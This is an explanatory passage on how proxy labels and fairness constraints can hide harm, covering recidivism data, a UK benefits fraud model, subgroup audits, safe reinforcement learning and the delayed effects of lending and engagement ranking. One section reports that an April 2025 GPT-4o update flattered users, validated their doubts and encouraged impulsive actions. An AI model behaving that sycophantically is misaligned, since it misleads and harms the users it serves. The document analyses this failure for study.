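A developer can check how a feature relates to the label, but usually has no data on how it relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had this problem with the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. The data included real rearrests, but the researchers had to simulate the crimes under a range of assumptions. The model that left out a person's area predicted crime better if people from high-policing areas committed fewer crimes than others of the same age and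 arrest record, while the model that included it predicted better if they committed sufficiently more. The choice of features therefore depends on an assumption about crime that a court can't verify from the experiment.

Medical data allow a firmer test because they include illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a privacy-protected version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data to train two models to predict cost. One used all 150 features, and the other used the 128 that remained after past costs and demographic information were removed. At every program size tested, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

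### Refused payments as a label for fraud

Universal Credit is a UK benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk, and a caseworker then approves or declines the ones with high scores.

Fraud requires dishonesty, but a caseworker sees only whether a claim adds up. Someone may have entered the wrong rent or misunderstood a question about who lives with them. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which reports on a National Audit Office review, describes a model trained on past claims and fraud referrals that can flag new claims for possible "fraud and error". DWP's published estimate of losses also combines the two. For advances in 2024–25, that estimate was between zero and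 £60 million.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July, describes the outcome in two ways. The main text refers to requests that a caseworker "confirmed to be fraudulent", while the statistical annex counts a referral as correct if the caseworker denied payment. The two descriptions match only if caseworkers never refuse a request for an honest mistake. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system from December 2025, gives the training target as "historic Advances outcome data" and withholds further details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the labels record honest mistakes rather than fraud.

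The assessment compares how often the model refers each group with how often those referrals are correct. Non-UK nationals were more likely than UK nationals to be referred, but caseworkers were no more likely to reject their requests after a referral. Some age groups were referred more often than people aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were less often correct. DWP plans to retrain the model to reduce these mismatches, but considers it reasonable to keep using it until then. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis also found disparities by disability and marital status.

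These comparisons can show where a model departs from caseworkers' decisions, but not whether those decisions are biased. If caseworkers refused honest applicants from one group more readily than from another, those refusals would count as correct referrals. DWP has some protection against this because caseworkers do not see the risk score or know that the model made the referral, and they also receive a randomly chosen control group. The control group provides labels for people the model would not have flagged, but it does not separate fraud from error.

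Labels of this kind also miss fraud that nobody catches. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a welfare model that labels people 1 if they received a demand to repay benefits and 0 otherwise. The paper acknowledges that the people labelled 0 will include some who should have been labelled 1. If investigators look harder at some groups than at others, the missed cases will be unevenly spread across those groups, as they are with arrests.

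### When a constraint can offset a biased label

A constraint can still be useful when the label is biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that a fairness constraint can bring decisions closer to the true outcome even when it makes predictions of the label less accurate. They studied data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In these data, Black defendants had risk scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people. A standard model trained on the data widened the racial gap in high-risk ratings.

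Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then required the model to rate equal shares of Black and other defendants as high risk, a constraint known as demographic parity. Measured against the recorded outcome, accuracy fell by about 31 percent for Black defendants and 4.5 percent for everyone else. Critics of such constraints object that the model rates more people as low risk whom the police later rearrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this objection counts arrests rather than crimes. If arrests overstate how much more often Black defendants reoffend, a constraint that narrows the gap in ratings corrects the error.

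They say this holds only if the correction is about as large as the bias in the arrest data, or smaller. Suppose rearrest rates are 45 percent for one group and 30 percent for another, and the constraint removes the whole 15-point gap from the predictions. If the groups reoffend equally often, the constraint is exactly right. If the true gap is 5 points, the constraint overcorrects, but the predicted gap is now wrong by 5 points instead of 10. If the true gap is 12 points, the constraint increases the error from 3 points to 12.

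The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well the bias is estimated. There is good evidence that the bias is large for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people make up 29 percent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of people who use illegal drugs. For violent crime, they rely partly on comparisons between arrests and convictions, and they acknowledge that convictions may be biased too. They also note that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so they could not test their constrained model against actual offending.

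Even when the gap between groups is correct, the model may not have identified the right people. The constraint changes how many members of each group get a high-risk rating, but the model still selects them using patterns in the arrest data. Some of the accuracy lost under the constraint may have reflected real information about who was dangerous.

The effect of a flawed label also depends on the kind of constraint. Demographic parity compares only the model's ratings, so errors in the arrest records cannot distort the comparison. Calibration and error-rate constraints compare ratings with labels, so flaws in the labels affect them, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report similar results with an error-rate constraint. The health algorithm was already close to calibrated on cost, so requiring such calibration would have done almost nothing for the Black patients the score missed.

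## When the label is right but the statistic hides the harm

Even when every label is correct, a constraint limits only the statistic. Many patterns of harm can produce the same statistic, and some are much worse than others.

### Errors that cancel out

In the grade-prediction experiment, the gap between women's and men's average errors could be at most 0.05 grade points. Suppose a model overestimates half of the women by 0.40 and underestimates the other half by 0.40, while it overestimates every man by 0.02. The women's errors average 0 and the men's average 0.02, so

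g = |0 − 0.02| − 0.05 = −0.03,

and the model passes. If a university admits applicants with a predicted average of at least 3.0, it will turn away women in the underestimated half whose real average would have been 3.3. More data would only make the algorithm more certain that the gap is 0.02.

The average size of the errors, whatever their direction, would expose the problem. It is 0.40 for women and 0.02 for men. But it counts overestimates, which help applicants, the same as underestimates. The average underestimate, with overestimates counted as zero, measures the harm more closely, at 0.20 for women and 0 for men.

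Comparing smaller groups could also reveal the harm, but only if someone thought to compare the right ones. If the underestimated women all went to state schools and the overestimated ones to private schools, the gap between these two groups of women would be 0.80.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, study models that look fair on every group named in a constraint but treat some combinations of those groups badly. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, although it can happen unintentionally. In their example, a population is half black and half white, each race is half male, and a model accepts only black men and white women.

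| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can satisfy constraints that require equal rejection rates across race and across gender, yet still reject every black woman and every white man.

The example is extreme, but milder versions occur in real data. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), used four data sets: crime in US communities, bar exam results, students' course performance and adult incomes. The researchers trained models to have similar false positive rates across groups defined by one attribute at a time. On every data set except the bar exam results, these models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained with subgroups in mind.

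The proposed remedy is to apply the constraint to a very large collection of subgroups at once. For each subgroup g, let α(g) be its share of the population and β(g) the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The model must satisfy

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ for every g in the collection.

In the example, black women have an α of 0.25 and a β of 0.50, so the product is 0.125. The version for false positive rates works the same way, except that α includes only subgroup members whose true label is 0.

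The constraint multiplies each subgroup's difference from the overall acceptance rate by α, the subgroup's share of the population, so it is more lenient for small subgroups. Some leniency is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably measure a rate for a handful of people. Without a restriction on which subgroups count, any imperfect model would also be unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong. But with the limit γ set at 0.005, the acceptance rate can differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 10 percent of the population, and by 50 points for one that makes up 1 percent.

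### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) subgroups of people who share some set of them. An auditor can avoid checking each one by training a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example, guessing "rejected" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guess that ignores race and gender. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is essentially the same problem as finding a prediction rule with this kind of advantage.

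They build the search into training as a game between two algorithms, an auditor and a learner. In each round, the auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner adds a penalty for that subgroup and trains again. The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

The main drawback of enforcing fairness across subgroups is lower accuracy. Kearns and colleagues predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, using 18 protected attributes, mostly about race. Always guessing "low" is wrong 30 percent of the time. The most accurate model was wrong about 12 percent of the time, and removing all the unfairness the auditor could find raised this to about 21 percent, which eliminated half of the model's advantage over guessing. Partial fairness reduced accuracy less. In their follow-up study, a rise in the error rate from 12 to 16 percent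 reduced the largest violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, that is like narrowing a 26-point gap to under 5 points. All these figures come from the training data, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

The auditor can also miss the worst-treated subgroup, because no known algorithm is both fast and certain to find it. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard, that the search stays hard even if the attributes follow a normal distribution and each subgroup is the half of the population on one side of a dividing line. Practical auditors therefore rely on shortcuts, and the true unfairness may be greater than they report. Kearns and colleagues tested their shortcut by also checking 400 subgroups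 one by one, using only two attributes. During training, the largest violation among the 400 fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028, so the shortcut worked well there, but a one-by-one check is not practical with 18 attributes.

Someone also has to decide which subgroups to include. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation, and finds no clear rule for when to stop dividing people. Those four questions produce 2,520 combinations, so a survey of 10,000 people would average about four people per combination. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) therefore warns against simply treating every combination as a new protected group. The size-weighted constraint needs much less data, but only because it allows larger differences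 for small subgroups.

An audit of this kind can find only groups that the recorded attributes describe. A search over subgroups will miss the underestimated women if nothing in the records separates them from the overestimated ones, but a limit on the average underestimate will still cover them.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Many constraints compare groups by an error rate, such as the share of people with a disease whom a screening program fails to test. This rate can differ between groups even when the program applies the same rule to everyone, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the program treats them unequally.

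Suppose a clinic knows each patient's exact risk of diabetes and tests everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 percent. In one group of 1,000 people, half have a risk of 1 percent and half a risk of 3 percent. The group has 20 cases, and the clinic misses 5 of them, a false negative rate of 25 percent. In another group of 1,000, 100 people have a risk of 1 percent and 900 a risk of 3 percent. This group has 28 cases, and the clinic misses one, a false negative rate of under 4 percent.

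Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Unequal treatment would show at the margin, among people close to the threshold. An error rate also counts everyone further from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on how the group is treated.

They argue that decisions should instead follow a single threshold, which comes from weighing costs against benefits. If a test costs c and finding a case is worth b, testing a person with risk r is worthwhile when r · b is greater than c, or

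r > c / b.

A threshold of 1.5 percent implies that finding a case is worth about 67 times the cost of a test, including the patient's time and lost income.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, applied this threshold to about 18,000 people in a US health survey. They estimated each person's risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. The labels were unusually good because they came from blood tests given to everyone in the survey, and so did not depend on who had seen a doctor.

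| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a risk above 1.5% | 76% | 93% |
| False negative rate with a 1.5% threshold | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Threshold that makes the false negative rate 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

With one threshold for everyone, the program misses White patients with diabetes at least 17 times as often as Asian ones. Separate thresholds of 0.9 percent for White patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients make the two rates equal, but they leave some people in both groups worse off. An Asian patient with a 2 percent risk no longer gets a test, although its expected benefit is a third greater than its cost. A White patient with a 1 percent risk now gets one, although its expected benefit is a third less than its cost. The lower threshold helps some White patients by finding their diabetes, but if 1.5 percent is the right threshold, the cost of the extra tests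 to White patients as a whole is greater than the benefit.

The two equal false negative rates also hide a new difference in treatment. An Asian patient now qualifies for a test only at almost three times the risk required of a White patient.

Idaho legislators considered a bill that would have made such constraints compulsory by requiring the tools that courts use before trial to have equal error rates across groups. The bill, which Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) mention in a longer version of the 2018 paper, did not pass.

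*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures the problem as the share of people whose decision differs from the one a single threshold would give. In simulations and on two real data sets, this share usually rose as the researchers put more weight on equality between groups. The simulations are the better evidence, because people's true risks were unknown in the real data and the researchers used the predictions of a model trained on all the available features. They also warn that a constraint on race can put women of the advantaged race at a disadvantage, which is the kind of harm a subgroup audit looks for.

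### When comparing error rates helps

The argument for a single threshold assumes that the risk estimates are good. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe how a bank could discriminate with estimates that are accurate on average but deliberately crude. The bank would score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history, a form of illegal redlining.

Suppose 20 percent of applicants default in one neighbourhood and 5 percent in another, whatever their race. A bank scores applicants by their neighbourhood's default rate and lends only in the second. Its scores are calibrated for both races. But if 80 percent of minority applicants and 20 percent of majority applicants live in the first neighbourhood, the bank refuses 77 percent of the minority applicants who would have repaid and 17 percent of the majority applicants who would have repaid. A calibration constraint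 would not rule out this disparity, but comparing error rates would give an investigator good reason to ask what information the bank had ignored.

Error rates are also informative when a task should be equally hard for every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, probably because developers had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers. There is no reason to expect their speech to be harder to transcribe, so the gap points to a fault in the systems. Diabetes risk, by contrast, does differ between groups.

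Some people value equal error rates for their own sake. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a work of philosophy, argues that people should judge algorithms by the standards they apply to ordinary discrimination in hiring. It tentatively concludes that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, equalising false positive and false negative rates is sometimes right even if the scores are no longer calibrated. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could hold this view, but they want its supporters to acknowledge the harm to patients.

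The case against equal error rates is more convincing when the risks are well known. It is strong for the diabetes survey, which tested everyone. It is weaker for pretrial detention decisions, where both the risk estimates and the error rates are based on arrests. In those decisions, a gap in error rates is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a number to force to zero.

### The worst tenth of episodes

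Averages over time can hide harm in the same way as averages over people. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each complete attempt at the task is an episode. To limit harm, designers can assign a cost to each unwanted event, add up the costs in each episode, and set a budget for the average. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

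where π is the policy, J_R its expected reward per episode, J_C its expected cost per episode and d the budget.

Suppose the limit on average cost is 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

A common training method maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d) and raises the penalty weight λ whenever the average cost is over budget. Only the average cost affects the penalty, so a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode receives the same penalty as the policy with ten disasters in 100 episodes.

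Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the bad episodes directly. It is the average cost of the worst cases, and for the worst share α of them it is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. With 100 episodes and α at 0.1, this is the average of the ten highest costs, which is 100 in the example. The measure is not limited to robots. It can describe a language model's most harmful responses or, in the grade example, the tenth of women whom the model underestimates most, without anyone having to say what those women have in common.

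CVaR is an average over the worst episodes, so it can hide one that is much worse than the rest. If nine of the ten worst episodes have a harm score of 10 and the tenth has a score of 160, their average is 25, exactly at the limit.

### Safe on average

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms designed to limit average cost, measuring the average cost and the cost in the worst tenth of episodes. In the simplest of the three tasks, a simulated robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They tested each trained policy on 100 new episodes.

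| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Average within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | No |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | No |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | No |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | No |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | Yes |

Only CPO fits the paper's title. Its average cost was within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged more than five times the limit. Those episodes account for nearly three-quarters of its total cost, and the rest averaged about 6. The other four algorithms exceeded the limit on average, as did all four results from the two harder tasks, where the worst tenth averaged between 246 and 455. Anyone who checked the average would have noticed the problem in those cases.

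A later test on an object-pushing task produced two more policies like CPO's, whose low average cost hid a bad tail. One had an average cost of 20 and a worst-tenth cost of 204, and the other had 8 and 76. Both earned almost no reward, and CPO earned only about a ninth as much as the best algorithms in its task. The study therefore does not show a navigation policy that performs well and meets the average cost limit while still having a bad tail, although the mathematics does not rule one out.

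### When a tighter limit works

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst tenth within the budget using four kinds of stricter constraint:

- The policy avoids states from which a violation looks inevitable.
- The policy can see how much of its budget is left, and it loses reward once the budget runs out.
- The penalty weight depends on the ten most recent training episodes instead of the long-run average.
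- The algorithm predicts the full range of future costs for each action and penalises the worst part of that range.

None of the four kinds of constraint worked in the navigation tasks. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern was the same for all four.

Simulated walking and running robots gave the opposite result. The measure of harm was the number of steps on which the robot broke a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, a running task, SAC-Lagrangian broke the limit on 308 steps on average and 597 in the worst tenth. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, reduced both numbers to zero and still earned a reward of 2,868, compared with SAC-Lagrangian's 3,255. It kept the worst tenth within the budget in every training run on three of the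 four robot tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

OQ-SAC penalises the predicted worst costs, but a variant that penalised only the average also removed the tail on both tasks where the researchers tried it. In single training runs, SAC-Lagrangian also removed it when they lowered its target for the average cost from 25 to 10 on HalfCheetah and to 5 on Hopper, a hopping task. Its reward on HalfCheetah was 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's. A stricter limit on the average was therefore sometimes enough to fix the problem, although detecting it required CVaR.

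The two kinds of task may differ in whether a policy can be safe and successful in the same episode. A running robot can stay under the speed limit and still cover a lot of ground. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in every HalfCheetah episode and still earned a high reward. In one of the harder navigation tasks, safe episodes earned almost nothing, and in another, only 7 percent of episodes were safe. Hazards may lie where the robot needs to go, so any penalty strong enough to keep it away from them also stops it from reaching its goal.

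This explanation is plausible but unproven, because every success came from a walking or running task and every failure from a navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming tested it within navigation by varying the number of hazards, with one training run for each number. With one hazard, the policy earned a reward of 27.9 and had a cost of 41 in its worst tenth of episodes. With sixteen, the reward was 6.8 and the worst-tenth cost was 397. The run with two hazards did not fit the trend. Its policy stayed within the budget in 94 percent of episodes, but it earned no reward and had an average cost of 116 in its worst tenth.

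## When the harm comes after the label is recorded

The cost totals in the robot tests, whether averaged over all episodes or over the worst tenth, stop when the episode ends. Many systems have a similar cut-off. A bank records whether it approved a loan, a website records a click and a chatbot company records a rating, often within seconds of the system's action. If the output changes something in a person's life, such as their debts or opinions, the damage may appear months later, and a constraint on the earlier record will miss it even if every entry is correct.

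### Lending rules and later credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this gap with a model of a bank that lends to two groups. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, so a borrower who repays with probability ρ can expect a change of

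Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ).

This is positive if ρ is above two-thirds. The change in a group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with credit score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and the sum covers all scores. People who get no loan keep the score they had.

The bank usually has more at stake than the borrower, because it loses the amount it lent after a default but earns only interest after repayment. If a default costs it four times what a repayment earns, a loan is profitable only when ρ is above 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that if every profitable loan raises the borrower's expected score, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. A fairness constraint can lead the bank to make loans that lower that average.

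In an invented example, group A has 1,000 people and group B has 5,000. The bank earns one unit of profit from each repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Expected profit per loan | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | 200 | 4,500 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | 300 | 0 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 | 500 | 500 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends only to people in the first row, who make up 20 percent of A and 90 percent of B, and A's average score rises by 10.5 points. Demographic parity requires equal lending rates. Lending to 700 more people in A costs the bank 750 units of profit, while turning away 3,500 good customers in B would cost 1,750, so the bank lends to 90 percent of each group. A's average score falls by 2.25 points, even though the bank satisfies the constraint exactly and the lending rates on the day of the decision show no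 problem.

This harm occurs only if lending to A at B's original rate lowers A's average, which in the example happens at rates above 84 percent, and A is a small enough share of the population. If B had 2,000 members in the same proportions, turning some of them away would cost the bank less. The bank would then settle on a rate of 50 percent for both groups, which is the best rate for A and raises A's average by 12.75 points.

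Liu and colleagues also examined equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among the people who would repay. Whether it is safer than demographic parity depends on the case. In the example it does slightly more damage, lowering A's average by 3.2 points. In other cases it avoids harm that demographic parity causes, and it can even lead the bank to lend less to A than it would with no constraint.

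They then ran the model on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three lowered it. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting were assumptions. The simulation therefore shows that the harm is possible under realistic conditions, not that it occurred.

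A constraint that increases lending is also more likely to help if the bank underestimates how often people in A repay, because the bank then lends them too little to begin with. Liu and colleagues suggest that banks that can predict how loans affect scores could instead maximise the disadvantaged group's expected gain, subject to a limit on lost profit.

### Constraining the consequences

Such predictions are often hard to make. In 2025, Weber, Metevier and colleagues, in *Beyond Prediction*, introduced THEIA, an algorithm that needs only records of what happened after an earlier model made its predictions. Each record contains a person's features, the correct label, the old model's prediction and a later consequence, R, for which lower values are better. The constraint is

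g(θ) = E[R | new model, group] − τ ≤ 0,

where τ is a limit chosen by the user, such as the group's average consequence under the old model.

The recorded consequences followed from the old model's predictions, so THEIA adjusts them by importance sampling, the reweighting method from the insulin experiment. It multiplies each R by

(new model's probability of the recorded prediction) / (old model's probability of it).

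Suppose the old model approved half of a certain type of loan applicant at random, and the new one would approve 80 percent. Each approved applicant in the records then counts 1.6 times and each refused one 0.4 times. If later hardship averaged 2 among those approved and 6 among those refused, the estimate for the new model is

0.5 × 1.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 2.8,

compared with an average of 4 under the old model.

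As with insulin doses, this works only if the old model varied its decisions. The method also assumes that a prediction has the same consequences whichever model makes it. A new model that approved far more mortgages might raise house prices for everyone, an effect absent from the old records.

In the experiments, THEIA used 60 percent of the data to choose a candidate and 40 percent to test it. It gives the usual Seldonian guarantee for each constraint, here with δ set to 0.1.

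The first experiment used data on young people leaving foster care in the United States. The model predicted who would have a full-time job, and the researchers assumed that a positive prediction made financial aid more likely. The second used the records of 250,000 loan applicants and predicted who would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. In each experiment, the constraints required that consequences be no worse than under the old model for either of two groups. The groups were defined by race in the first experiment and by age in the second.

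In 500 trials at each data set size, every model that THEIA returned satisfied both constraints. Weber and colleagues also tested ordinary logistic regression and algorithms that enforce fairness at decision time, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, but none of these reliably satisfied both. In the foster care experiment, THEIA was about 90 percent accurate with little data, slightly below the other methods, but the difference disappeared as the data grew. It returned a model 90 percent of the time once it had an eighth of the available data. In the loan experiment, it needed only 0.4 percent of the data to return a model every time.

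The people in both data sets were real, but the researchers simulated the consequences. For foster care they used

R = −(αŶ + (1 − α)N),

where Ŷ is 1 if the model predicts a job and 0 otherwise, N is random noise whose distribution depends on race, and α sets how much the prediction matters. Under this formula, a group's average consequence improves exactly when the model predicts jobs for more of its members. The constraint therefore amounts to a minimum rate of positive predictions, which anyone could check on the day of the decision. The experiment is a fair test of the reweighting under noise, but not of the harder case in which the same decision helps one person and ruins another. The competing methods also had no access to the consequences. Their failures support Liu and colleagues' point about fairness at decision time more than they show that THEIA is the better algorithm.

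Measuring consequences later still requires a proxy. Weber and colleagues' main example is a social media platform that wants more engagement without more political polarisation. The platform limits a sentiment score measured after a user sees a post, which they describe as one of many possible indicators of polarisation. But a user can come to despise the other party while writing calmly, and a furious complaint about a cancelled train may have nothing to do with politics.

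### What people click and what they say they want

Social media platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Each kind served as a label for whether the user wanted to see the tweet.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested that label with 806 US Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to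 see tweets like it.

The table shows the differences between the engagement list and the chronological list in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
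| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users barely preferred the tweets it selected overall, and they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological timeline. The accounts users chose to follow cannot explain this, because both timelines reflect those choices.

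The audit is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because readers reported how they felt about their opponents immediately after each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarisation, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. That experiment could not detect slower changes, such as people learning to write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them.

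A newer audit suggests that the kind of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the personal values of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. On average, users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. Posts users liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. Posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative.

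People often reply in order to object. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of recorded engagement, but the ranking code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm could therefore learn to show people more of what they argue with. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

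### The GPT-4o update

Users give ratings deliberately, so ratings seem safer than clicks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

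OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

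A user can rate an answer before any harm from it appears. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can give a thumbs-up to an encouraging answer straight away, but may not find out for months whether quitting was a mistake.

The checks before release shared this weakness. OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version, and judged the update by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The data was fresh, but it reflected the same kind of immediate reaction as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

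This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. It is better evidence that positive ratings failed to reveal the problem than that they caused it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

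### When longer sessions leave people worse off

A company with no interest in exploiting its users can still make this mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make people happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

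In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gains an average value v from each item, such as a video, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the user would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self into watching another. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. For a user who visits the platform, the expected session length T and net benefit S are

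E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second the time when they are stuck. The rows below show the effects of moreishness when v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, except the last, which shows content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer.

| Content | Expected items watched | Expected net benefit |
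|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Moderately moreish (p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate (p = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer (q = 0.93) | 14 | 7 |

A session of 14 items can bring a benefit of 1 or of 7, and its length alone does not show which. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no net benefit. If the platform makes its content any more moreish, the user stops visiting. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

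In the model, some moreishness can leave users better off if making videos harder to stop watching also makes them more valuable, but the level that maximises engagement still leaves users with no net benefit. The right response therefore depends on the content, and a platform can't choose it from session length alone.

### Stated preferences are proxies too

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. A platform that accepts this still has to find out what those preferences are, most obviously by asking users. Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their answers, because answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

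*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. It argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide to these preferences. A quick survey answer may be closer to them, but answering a survey doesn't give people the information they lack.

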